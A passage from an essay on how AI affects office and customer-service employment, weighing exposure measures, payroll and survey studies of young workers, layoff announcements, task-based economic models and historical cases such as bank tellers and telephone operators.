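| Bookkeeping | Tax law and accounting standards | Complete | Totals at once, wrong categories perhaps at an audit | Very many |
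| Software development | Partial | Nearly complete, in the history of the code | Tests take seconds or minutes | Many small changes, few large designs |
| Legal work | Statutes and precedents, open to argument | Extensive but confidential | Sometimes only in a dispute years later | Many standard contracts, few similar lawsuits |
| Management | Few | Patchy, often without the reasons | Rarely clear | Few |

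Bookkeeping is the office work closest to customer service, but the easy check, whether the books balance, can miss important errors. If a clerk enters a $1,200 laptop as office supplies when the tax rules treat it as equipment, the books still balance, and the mistake may come to light only if an auditor looks at that entry two years later. Containment, when used to measure customer service, can also miss important errors.

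Shared memory might work even better in bookkeeping. Companies in the same country mostly follow the same tax law, so a lesson from one set of accounts can help with thousands of others. It might also work well in programming, because programming languages work the same way everywhere.

Software development is the office work whose results can be checked most quickly. An AI agent can write ten versions of a program, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to check, and a program can pass them all and still not be something customers want.

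Reviewing a standard lease resembles handling a routine customer contact, since the lawyer has a template and many earlier leases to compare. However, the lawyer may not learn that a clause was badly worded until it causes the client to lose a lawsuit ten years later. Managers get even less feedback, since a manager who closes a branch never sees what would have happened if it had stayed open. Much of a manager's job is also making exceptions and taking responsibility for them, which are the parts of customer service where better software helps least.

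If these features decide the order, bookkeeping and programming should change first, standard legal documents somewhat later and management last.

### Measuring exposure

Researchers usually estimate an occupation's exposure task by task. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Economists call this score β.

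In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which combines β with records of how people use its model, Claude. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and Claude's users do it often enough at work. The task gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by how much of the working day it takes.

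An invented accounts clerk shows how the two measures can differ.

| Task | Share of time | β | Use of Claude at work | Weight in observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering suppliers' emails | 30% | 1 | Does the task alone | 1 |
| Matching payments to invoices | 40% | 0.5 | Hardly any | 0 |
| Writing payment reminders | 10% | 1 | Helps the clerk | 0.5 |
| Counting stock in the warehouse | 20% | 0 | None | 0 |

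The clerk's β exposure is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 60%. Her observed exposure is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 35%.

Computing and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure (β) of 94%, but Claude covers only 33% of their tasks. Office and administrative occupations have a β of 90%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have no observed exposure.

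Some tasks are missing because nobody has used AI for them yet. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score to authorising repeat prescriptions, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude doing it. Legal limits, a lack of suitable software and the need for a person to check the result can all slow the adoption of AI.

Neither measure can show whether jobs will disappear. A clerk who works twice as fast may lose her job, or she may process twice as many invoices. β reflects what models could do in early 2023, and Anthropic's records leave out use of other companies' models. An average can also hide the one task that still needs a person. Anthropic cites the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who argue that employment effects may appear only once AI has reached every task in a job.

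Similar estimates have misled economists before. One well-known study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. Observed exposure fits official projections slightly better than β, which shows no relationship to them. For every 10 percentage points of additional coverage, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034.

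### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Comparing employment in more and less exposed occupations is a better test than exposure alone. The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by the team behind Stanford's payroll dashboard. It tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used ADP's payroll service.

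They used β to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Bookkeeping clerks, office clerks and bank tellers have relatively high exposure, while lawyers and financial managers have relatively low exposure. That is roughly the order the four features suggest.

The researchers found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%.

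Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each set had started with 1,000 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 890, which is 210 (19%) fewer than the 1,100 in the less exposed set. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

The shortfall has kept widening since July 2025, when it was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

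Employers have mostly cut back by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, and by at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Widespread dismissals would have raised that rate. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups of occupations, though the data leave out bonuses and overtime.

The way people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to distinguish occupations where Claude mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point above 40. Where Claude mostly helped, employment among young workers did not decline significantly, and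 workers in their forties did slightly better.

One possible reason is that beginners rely more on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge gained through practice. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly in occupations that depend heavily on codified knowledge, which fits the idea that written procedures make work easier to automate. But the pattern is no longer statistically significant when researchers account for how many graduates work in each occupation.

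### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these changes, but they rule out some simple alternatives. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and it barely changes when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found a larger role for remote work. In their analysis of online profiles and job advertisements, accounting for it considerably weakened the link between AI exposure and employment.

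Accounting for education changes the results more in the payroll data. At firms that had used ADP since 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. When the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell to 9 points and was only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer significant.

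The right figure depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be reducing demand for graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap appears in occupations that employ few graduates, where it extends to workers aged 30. Customer service representatives show the same age pattern.

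Part of the decline also came before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points only reversed the pandemic boom, and this reversal was roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because they took young people's relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

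Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows more exposed young workers doing better than less exposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau estimates migration may explain part of the disagreement.

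*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also acknowledges that estimates accounting for overall changes in each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The evidence for a gap among young office workers is fairly strong, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country or attributed entirely to AI.

### Studies that find little effect

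The best evidence on people who use AI comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared, and compared workplaces in the same way. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

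Slow adoption doesn't explain this result. Employers encouraged about 43% of the workers to use chatbots and prohibited only 6% from using them. Where employers combined encouragement with company tools and training, 93% of workers used chatbots. Nearly one in five users saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot. But 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work, which helps explain why their hours did not change.

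Humlum and Vestergaard also report that early-career employment has fallen in exposed occupations, but that the firms adopting AI did not account for the decline. This seriously challenges the idea that AI is responsible, because if it were, the losses should be largest where employers use it most. In the United States, by contrast, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. But these states may differ in many other ways.

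Using a US household survey, Anthropic found that unemployment among workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI has not risen significantly since ChatGPT appeared, compared with workers who have no exposure. The test could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Anthropic also found that young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was only just significant. The unemployment figures for exposed occupations may miss graduates who can't find a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report.

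Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab looked more broadly at how workers are spread across occupations. They expected the share of workers in vulnerable occupations to fall if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. In an article for Brookings, they reported that the labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In February 2026, the Budget Lab's executive director, Martha Gimbel, told Fortune (2026) that there still didn't seem to be "major macroeconomic effects". People from jobs highly exposed to AI weren't staying unemployed for longer, either.

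These findings are mostly compatible with the payroll study. Fewer than 100 of every 1,000 workers in the ADP sample are aged 22 to 25, and about 57% of that age group worked in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, which is at most 57 people. If their numbers had kept pace with less exposed jobs, there would now be about 63 of them, but there are about 51. A shortfall of 12 jobs per 1,000 workers could greatly worsen the prospects of new graduates without visibly changing the national occupational mix. The mix also wouldn't change if an employer hired an experienced bookkeeper instead of a beginner.

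The Danish study covers a period before most companies could use capable AI agents. It also concentrates on chatbots that help employees rather than software that handles a task alone. A company that automated its invoices without giving its staff a chatbot might count as a non-adopter.

A research review published by Brookings describes the evidence as inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups "premature". That judgement is fair about what caused the losses but less convincing about young workers' prospects, because payroll records and Anthropic's survey analysis both suggest that fewer of them are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI.

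### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development is a good test of how quickly AI's abilities turn into lost jobs, because AI has progressed rapidly in this field. The independent evaluator METR measures this progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

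Those newer tasks have answers that can be checked, unlike much office work. But METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are harder to score. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours still fails half the tasks of that length. If a project required four such tasks and the results were independent, the model would complete all four on its first attempt only about 6% of the time. A programmer who checks the model's work at each stage can succeed far more often, which is one reason companies still need programmers.

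AI can also greatly increase how much code working programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes don't seem to have been unusually faulty. But developers can also meet a target for the number of changes by submitting smaller ones.

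Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how the two increases could fit together. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work needed to release a program, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases the same team can produce is then multiplied by

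1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8)

If coding takes 36% of the team's time, the calculation gives a 30% increase in the software it releases. The rest of the time goes on deciding what to build, reviewing code, fixing problems and persuading other people to approve the result. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more software. The real causes may be different, but the calculation shows why automating one task can have a limited effect on output.

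This limit isn't permanent, because AI can also help with reviews and design. Until it does, an employer that cuts programmers in proportion to the growth in code will have too few people for the remaining work. Programmers' jobs also depend on how much more software customers buy when its price falls.

### How many businesses use AI

Adoption also lags far behind the technology. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures published in December 2026. Most businesses are small, so the share of workers whose employers use AI could be considerably higher.

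Gallup surveyed employees instead, and reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. The 53% includes people who occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email, and such limited use is unlikely to let an employer cut their jobs.

Even regular use of AI often has no visible effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Companies may therefore still cut many jobs as they learn to use AI properly. But AI may also continue to save time without saving enough money to change their staffing, as the Danish results suggest.

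### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Some employers already give AI as a reason for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the layoffs that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%, to AI (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). In the first 11 months of 2026, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report December 2025*, 2026).

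AI's share of announced job cuts grew from about 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% in the same period of 2026. Part of this increase comes from a 41% fall in total cuts, since the US government had announced very large reductions in 2025. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the same number of AI-related cuts would have made up 12%.

The monthly figures also vary widely. Through July, employers had blamed AI for 112,713 cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Subtracting that number and November's from the annual total leaves only about 8,700 for August, September and October combined. A few large companies can therefore make AI's role appear to rise or fall sharply.

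The household goods company Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Its plan may account for much of the month's increase. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, more than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had more cuts than any other state. But product supply mostly means making and moving goods, and the reductions will take years, so the plan is little evidence of whether office work is following customer service.

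Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the layoff figures, as saying that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Insurance work is more like customer service than factory work is, because claims have written rules and extensive records. A continued rise in insurance cuts would therefore be better evidence for the systems-engineering argument.

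Even the full annual count averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the 1.7 million people whom US employers laid off or discharged in July. The broader economy did weaken in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4%, and a single weak month can have many causes.

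Nobody checks whether the reasons employers give are true. A company whose sales have fallen may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising, a practice known as "AI washing". Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. The count can also be too low, because some employers avoid mentioning AI. Layoff announcements also leave out reduced hiring, which accounts for most of the adjustment in the payroll study.

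A company's records could help distinguish job cuts made possible by automation from cuts that use it as an excuse. They would show which tasks the software took over, whether it was doing them before the cuts, and whether the remaining staff kept up with the work without contractors. Commonwealth Bank's claims about its voice bot failed that kind of test in 2025.

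## How higher demand and new tasks can offset the losses

Layoff announcements, even when accurate, cover only the jobs that disappear. The last step of the systems-engineering argument is that too few new jobs will appear to replace them. Economists who doubt this usually point out that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and that technology has repeatedly created work nobody did before.

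### Tasks, machines and the demand for labour

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known model of how these forces combine, and set it out for general readers in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats everything an economy produces as the result of many tasks, such as baking a loaf, checking a lease or answering a question about a bill. Machines can't do some of these tasks. For the rest, employers use people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, while new products and methods add tasks that, at first, only people can do.

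In the simplest version, buyers always spend the same share of their money on each task. The total that employers pay for labour is then

W × L = s × Y

Here W is the average wage, L is the number of workers, Y is the value of everything the economy produces, and s is the share of tasks that people do. Suppose machines take over a share a of all tasks from people. Suppose also that new tasks for people, making up a share n of the total, replace old ones that machines did. For small changes, the percentage change in W × L is roughly

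(change in Y) − a/s + n/s

The change in Y is the productivity effect. Cheaper production makes the economy richer, so spending rises on every task, including those that people still do. The displacement effect is a/s, the share of their tasks that people lose, and the reinstatement effect is n/s, the share they gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo's full model also lets spending shift between tasks and between industries, which adds more terms.

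The displacement effect is the same however good the machine is, but the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. In the simple version, automating a share a of tasks raises output by a × ln(p/m), where p is the cost of having a person do the task and m is the cost of having a machine do it. The table assumes that people do 60% of all tasks and that machines take over another 1% of the total.

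| Machine's cost, compared with a person's | Displacement effect | Productivity effect | Change in total pay, without new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −1.7% | +0.1% | −1.6% |
| 50% | −1.7% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| 10% | −1.7% | +2.3% | +0.6% |

A machine that is barely cheaper than a person is therefore the worst case for labour, because workers lose the task but the economy saves almost nothing to spend on other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies", and self-checkout tills are a common example. Without new tasks, workers as a whole gain in this version of the model only if the machine costs less than about a fifth of what a person costs.

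At the prices in the earlier staffing example, a four-minute contact costs $3.42 with an American representative and $0.99 with an AI agent. The employer saves about 71%, well short of four-fifths. An offshore representative on $20,000 a year costs about $1.07 per contact, so AI saves only about $0.08. In that comparison, AI is an almost perfect case of a so-so technology. At $0.20 per contact, AI would cost about 6% as much as the American representative and 19% as much as the offshore one. Cheaper AI would lead more employers to automate, but each automated contact would also free more money for other things.

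The model predicts workers' total earnings, not how many have jobs. If wages fall easily, everybody may keep a job but earn less. Otherwise, some people lose their jobs. Research by the investment firm Apollo suggests that lower pay may already be part of the adjustment, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*. Apollo measured exposure with one AI company's usage data and could match only 321 of about 800 occupations. Its most dramatic result, a 24.3% gap for service workers, comes from a small subsample.

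Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, and reinstatement raised it by almost exactly as much. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. New tasks can therefore keep pace with automation, but they don't always, since they offset only half of the displacement in the second period.

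### How many more contacts would save 800 jobs

The effect on a single occupation depends mainly on how much more of its work people buy when the price falls. The company in the staffing example had 800 representatives handling 10 million contacts a year at six minutes each. Suppose a minute of a representative's time costs $1 and an AI agent costs $1 per contact. Before automation, the average contact costs $6. The AI agent then takes the easier half, and representatives spend eight minutes on each of the rest, so the average falls to ($1 + $8) / 2 = $4.50.

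The company now needs 533 representatives, leaving aside customers who come back. To need 800 again, it would have to receive 800/533 = 1.5 times as many contacts, with the same mix of easy and difficult ones. A 25% fall in price would have to bring a 50% rise in quantity, which means an elasticity of demand of

ln(1.5) / ln(6/4.5) ≈ 1.4

The logarithms treat the price cut as a series of small cuts, with the quantity rising by 1.4% for each 1% cut. If a tenth of the AI agent's customers return to a representative, the average cost is $4.90, the company needs 587 people, and the required elasticity rises to about 1.5.

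The elasticity of demand needed to preserve representatives' jobs is always above 1 when the AI agent costs anything. If the agent were free, all the money spent on contacts would go to representatives, so an elasticity of exactly 1, which keeps total spending constant, would be enough to preserve their jobs. When part of the money goes to an AI company, total spending has to grow for representatives to receive the same amount.

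The calculation also depends on some contacts still requiring a person. The economist Michael Webb, in 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes*, calls this condition "complementarity". If the AI agent could handle every contact, representatives would have no work even with ten times as many contacts.

An elasticity of 1.4 seems high for customer service. Hardly anybody wants to contact their bank more often, and most customers can already call for free, so they'd notice cheaper service mainly as a shorter wait. Some people who now put up with a wrong charge would dispute it if they could get an immediate answer. But a company that learns from its customer contacts also fixes the confusing bills that cause them, which leads to fewer contacts.

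Businesses are the actual buyers of customer service, and their demand could respond much more to lower prices. A small online shop that can't afford a telephone line today might open one, and a larger firm might offer support at night or in more languages. However, these buyers may mostly want the cheap contacts that don't need a representative. If only a fifth of the new contacts needed one, for eight minutes each, the company would need another 12.5 million contacts to restore the 267 lost posts, an increase of 125% instead of 50%.

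Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity directly. The number of American customer service representatives fell 9% between 2023 and 2025, so any extra demand AI created was not enough to keep the occupation from shrinking. Offshoring and other changes also affected the number, so the fall doesn't prove that the elasticity is low.

### Weavers and bank tellers

Demand has sometimes grown more than enough to offset the labour saved by new technology. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen describes how power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century. The number of factory weavers still rose. Since each yard took only one-fiftieth of the labour, output must have grown more than fifty-fold. People owned few clothes and wanted more, so cheap cloth had a huge market.

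That kind of growth can run out. In later research on textiles, steel and cars, Bessen found that employment in each industry rose for decades as technology improved, then fell as it kept improving. Someone with two shirts will buy more when the price halves, but probably not once they own thirty. Demand for customer service seems similarly limited, at least among people who can already reach the companies they deal with.

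Economists' most common example is bank tellers. Automated teller machines (ATMs) took over handing out cash, and the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Tellers also spent more time selling services and getting to know customers. Bessen concludes that teller jobs did not disappear.

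By his figures, urban banks had 65% as many tellers per branch and 43% more branches, which would leave them with about 93% as many tellers as before. Branches would have had to increase by 54% to keep the number level, so the figures suggest a small fall unless growth elsewhere made up for it. ATMs were also not the only reason for the new branches. During the same decades, many American states removed limits on where banks could open branches, and a federal law of 1994 let banks open them across state lines.

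But the number of teller jobs later fell. It was about 608,000 in 2006, and official forecasters expected it to grow 13% by 2016 because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls. Instead it dropped to about 560,000 by 2010 and 339,200 by 2025, a loss of 44% in 19 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further fall of 13% by 2035, as customers deposit cheques with their phones and staff in one place serve several branches by video.

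Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, explains the change by what each technology replaced. ATMs automated one task inside a bank, while mobile banking replaced the whole trip there. The share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. The shift also depended on a law passed in 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same force as ink ones, which let banks do without paper.

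Adam Schickling, the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, believes that AI is still in its "ATM phase". He argues that today's models automate some tasks and help with many more, and that larger job losses would require companies to reorganise work around the models. This fits the evidence fairly well for office work in general, but less well for customer service. An AI assistant that drafts a reply resembles the ATM, but an AI agent that completes a refund handles the whole request without a representative. The number of representatives is also already falling, whereas the number of tellers didn't fall for decades after the first ATMs.

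Schickling notes that banks hired loan officers, credit analysts and, later, cybersecurity specialists. These jobs belong in any count of the net effect, but few tellers could simply move into them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an American loan officer typically needs a university degree and earns a median of $76,690 a year, while a teller needs a high school diploma and earns $43,030.

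### Does cheaper technology expand outsourcing?

Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist who pointed to growth in Philippine call centres, thinks AI is already raising demand for their work. He compares labour with coal. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Fortune (2026) reports that Slok expects demand for professional work to rise similarly as its price falls, which he calls the "Jevons employment effect".

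"Lower cost per interaction does not mean fewer interactions," Slok wrote in a passage Rogelberg quotes. Slok expects companies to serve more customers, open more channels and enter more markets. Even if they do, representatives could still lose their jobs. Jevons was writing about the total coal burned, and the equivalent here is the total hours people work on contacts. In the example above, the company could receive 40% more contacts and still need only 747 representatives instead of 800.

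Slok's evidence doesn't test the claim well either. Growth in Manila may partly be work that moved there from Ohio, and Revelio's worldwide estimate is falling. In August, Slok (2026) cited national unemployment rates in the Philippines and India, but those rates cover too many other jobs to show a slow decline in outsourcing.

Slok also believes, more broadly, that AI is creating jobs, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Apollo chief economist says there’s ‘zero evidence’ AI is killing jobs*. "Zero evidence" is too strong, given the payroll records for young workers and the surveys in which employers say they have cut representatives because of AI. But the evidence does support his scepticism about losses across the whole economy.

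Radiology, Huang's favourite example, also has to be interpreted carefully. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that computers would make radiologists unnecessary. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Rogelberg that the number of American radiologists has instead grown by 10% in a decade and that there is a large shortage of them, which disproves the prediction. But total US employment grew by 13.0% between 2014 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so radiology jobs have grown no faster than jobs overall. An ageing population would also need more scans even without AI. To credit AI with the growth, researchers would have to show that hospitals using it to read scans hired more radiologists than similar hospitals that didn't.

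### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

People can also find work at entirely new tasks. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940, according to Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) in *New Frontiers*. The estimate uses a US Census Bureau index of the job titles people write on their forms. The bureau adds a title when enough people report it and no existing one fits. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

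The 60% is an estimate, because the bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that workers are spread evenly over the titles within an occupation. If an occupation has a million workers and 40 titles, 30 of them new, the method counts 750,000 people in new work, even if most of the workers hold the ten old titles. The researchers checked the method against the complete records of the 1940 census. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more people in new work, but the number rose less than one for one.

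The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, newer research by the same four economists, uses people's own descriptions of their jobs. It found that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. That is hard to reconcile with the 60% figure, even though the two start from different years. If the 60% had built up evenly between 1940 and 2018, about 37 points of it would date from after 1970, about twice the newer estimate. New work is clearly a large part of employment, but "most jobs didn't exist in 1940" may overstate how large.

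Both figures are also gross, meaning they don't subtract the work that disappeared. The index can't show how much did, because the bureau seldom deletes titles that somebody may still report. A new title may also describe a new specialism within a familiar job. For example, "sommelier", added in 2010, is a specialism within waiting at table.

The finding that matters most for AI is about where new work comes from. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers do, so a patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched mail handlers. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, so a method of strengthening fingernails matched nail technicians, and a patent could be in both classes. To separate cause from coincidence, they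 traced the later patents back to breakthroughs made two decades earlier.

Augmentation led to new job titles and more employment, while automation reduced employment and led to no new titles. The losses from automation also seem to have grown since 1980 while the gains from augmentation have not, although the researchers warn that their measures are too crude to be sure. On this evidence, automating work does not create new work to make up for the losses. An AI agent that closes refund requests is automation, and closing more of them will not create many new tasks. New work would have to come from things that AI makes possible and that still require human expertise.

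Demand also affects where new kinds of work appear. Occupations that lost business to Chinese imports gained new job titles more slowly, while those serving growing age groups gained them faster. This helps explain why new work for people without degrees has moved from factories and offices into health and personal care since 1980, usually for lower pay. A customer service representative with a high school diploma is more likely to find new work in health or personal care than in a profession.

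The MIT Stone Center reports that workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new kinds of jobs, and that these jobs pay more than existing ones for people with similar backgrounds. The extra pay is four times as large when the work comes from new technology, and it shrinks as more people learn the skill. Young people have therefore usually been the first to benefit from new work, but employers are now hiring fewer of them in occupations exposed to AI.

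### The telephone operators

The best historical evidence on who loses from this adjustment comes from telephone operators, whose work was much like customer service. In the early 20th century, thousands of young American women connected calls by hand at switchboards. An automatic switch had existed since 1892, but the number of operators kept rising until about 1920, and the last manual exchange survived until around 1980, as Webb tells 80,000 Hours. He attributes the delay mostly to fixed costs, since new equipment cost nearly as much in a village exchange as in a city one but replaced only one operator instead of many.

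James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to these women in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). AT&T converted its telephone exchanges to mechanical switching city by city, and more than half of the US network had been converted by 1940. The staggered conversions let the researchers compare cities just after a conversion with cities still waiting for one. They looked separately at young women entering the labour market and at women who were already operators.

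Later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, even though one of the most common jobs for women their age had almost vanished. More of them worked as typists and secretaries or in restaurants and other services, and some of these jobs were new. But ten years after a telephone exchange converted, the women who had been its operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

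A study would have to track both total employment and the operators themselves to capture the recovery as well as the operators' losses. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Webb, people who lose their jobs when a big plant closes often find other work, but their pay stays about 25% lower. He thinks older workers in a town with a single large employer suffer most, while young people in cities can usually change direction.

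Contact centres have high turnover, so more of the job cuts can come from not replacing people who leave. That protects current staff better than AT&T's conversions did. AI may also spread faster than those conversions, because one AI agent can go live in Ohio and Manila in the same week. But connecting it to each company's systems costs money however few representatives it replaces, so the smallest employers may again be the last to adopt it. The generation after the telephone operators could take jobs typing letters or serving lunch, which machines couldn't yet do. Whether people entering the workforce today will have similar options depends on whether AI also learns the new tasks.

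### Which tasks leave the job

Automation can change both a job's pay and the number of people who do it, and the two can move in opposite directions. David Autor and Neil Thompson explain why in *Expertise* (2025) by asking whether the tasks that machines remove need more or less expertise than the tasks that remain.

If machines take over the simple tasks in a job, the remaining work requires more skill, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. If they take over the expert tasks, more people can do the rest, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of US data. After computers took over routine calculation from accounting clerks, there were fewer clerks, but they did more demanding work for better pay. Computers also took over much of the inventory clerks' work that had required knowledge, and that occupation grew while its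 pay fell behind.

The two kinds of customer-service AI should therefore affect representatives differently. An AI agent that handles password resets leaves disputes and exceptions to a smaller group of representatives, whose skill and pay ought to rise. An AI assistant gives newcomers much of the knowledge that only experienced colleagues used to have, which makes experience less valuable and the job easier to enter. A company that uses both could employ fewer representatives without paying them more.

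In Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, Clara Shih, who ran Salesforce's AI business and then Meta's business AI group, uses similar research by Autor to describe three outcomes. She expects AI to replace people directly where it takes over a large share of the tasks, as in translation and customer service. Where it removes routine bottlenecks, as she believes it does for programmers, workers can move on to harder problems while demand grows. The third outcome is more jobs but worse ones, as happened with taxi drivers when satellite navigation removed the need to know the streets and ride-hailing apps brought in many new drivers.

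When Shih was building these products, she expected them to free support staff to solve difficult problems and get to know customers. She now says this has "primarily not been true". Her account is one executive's impression, and she has reasons to stress the harm because she left to found a charity for young job seekers. But her account is unfavorable to the industry she helped build, and it is consistent with the hiring freezes some employers reported in Gartner's surveys. In the same surveys, seven in ten leaders were also moving representatives to new roles within service, so what she originally expected has happened for some representatives.

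### The jobs that AI has added so far

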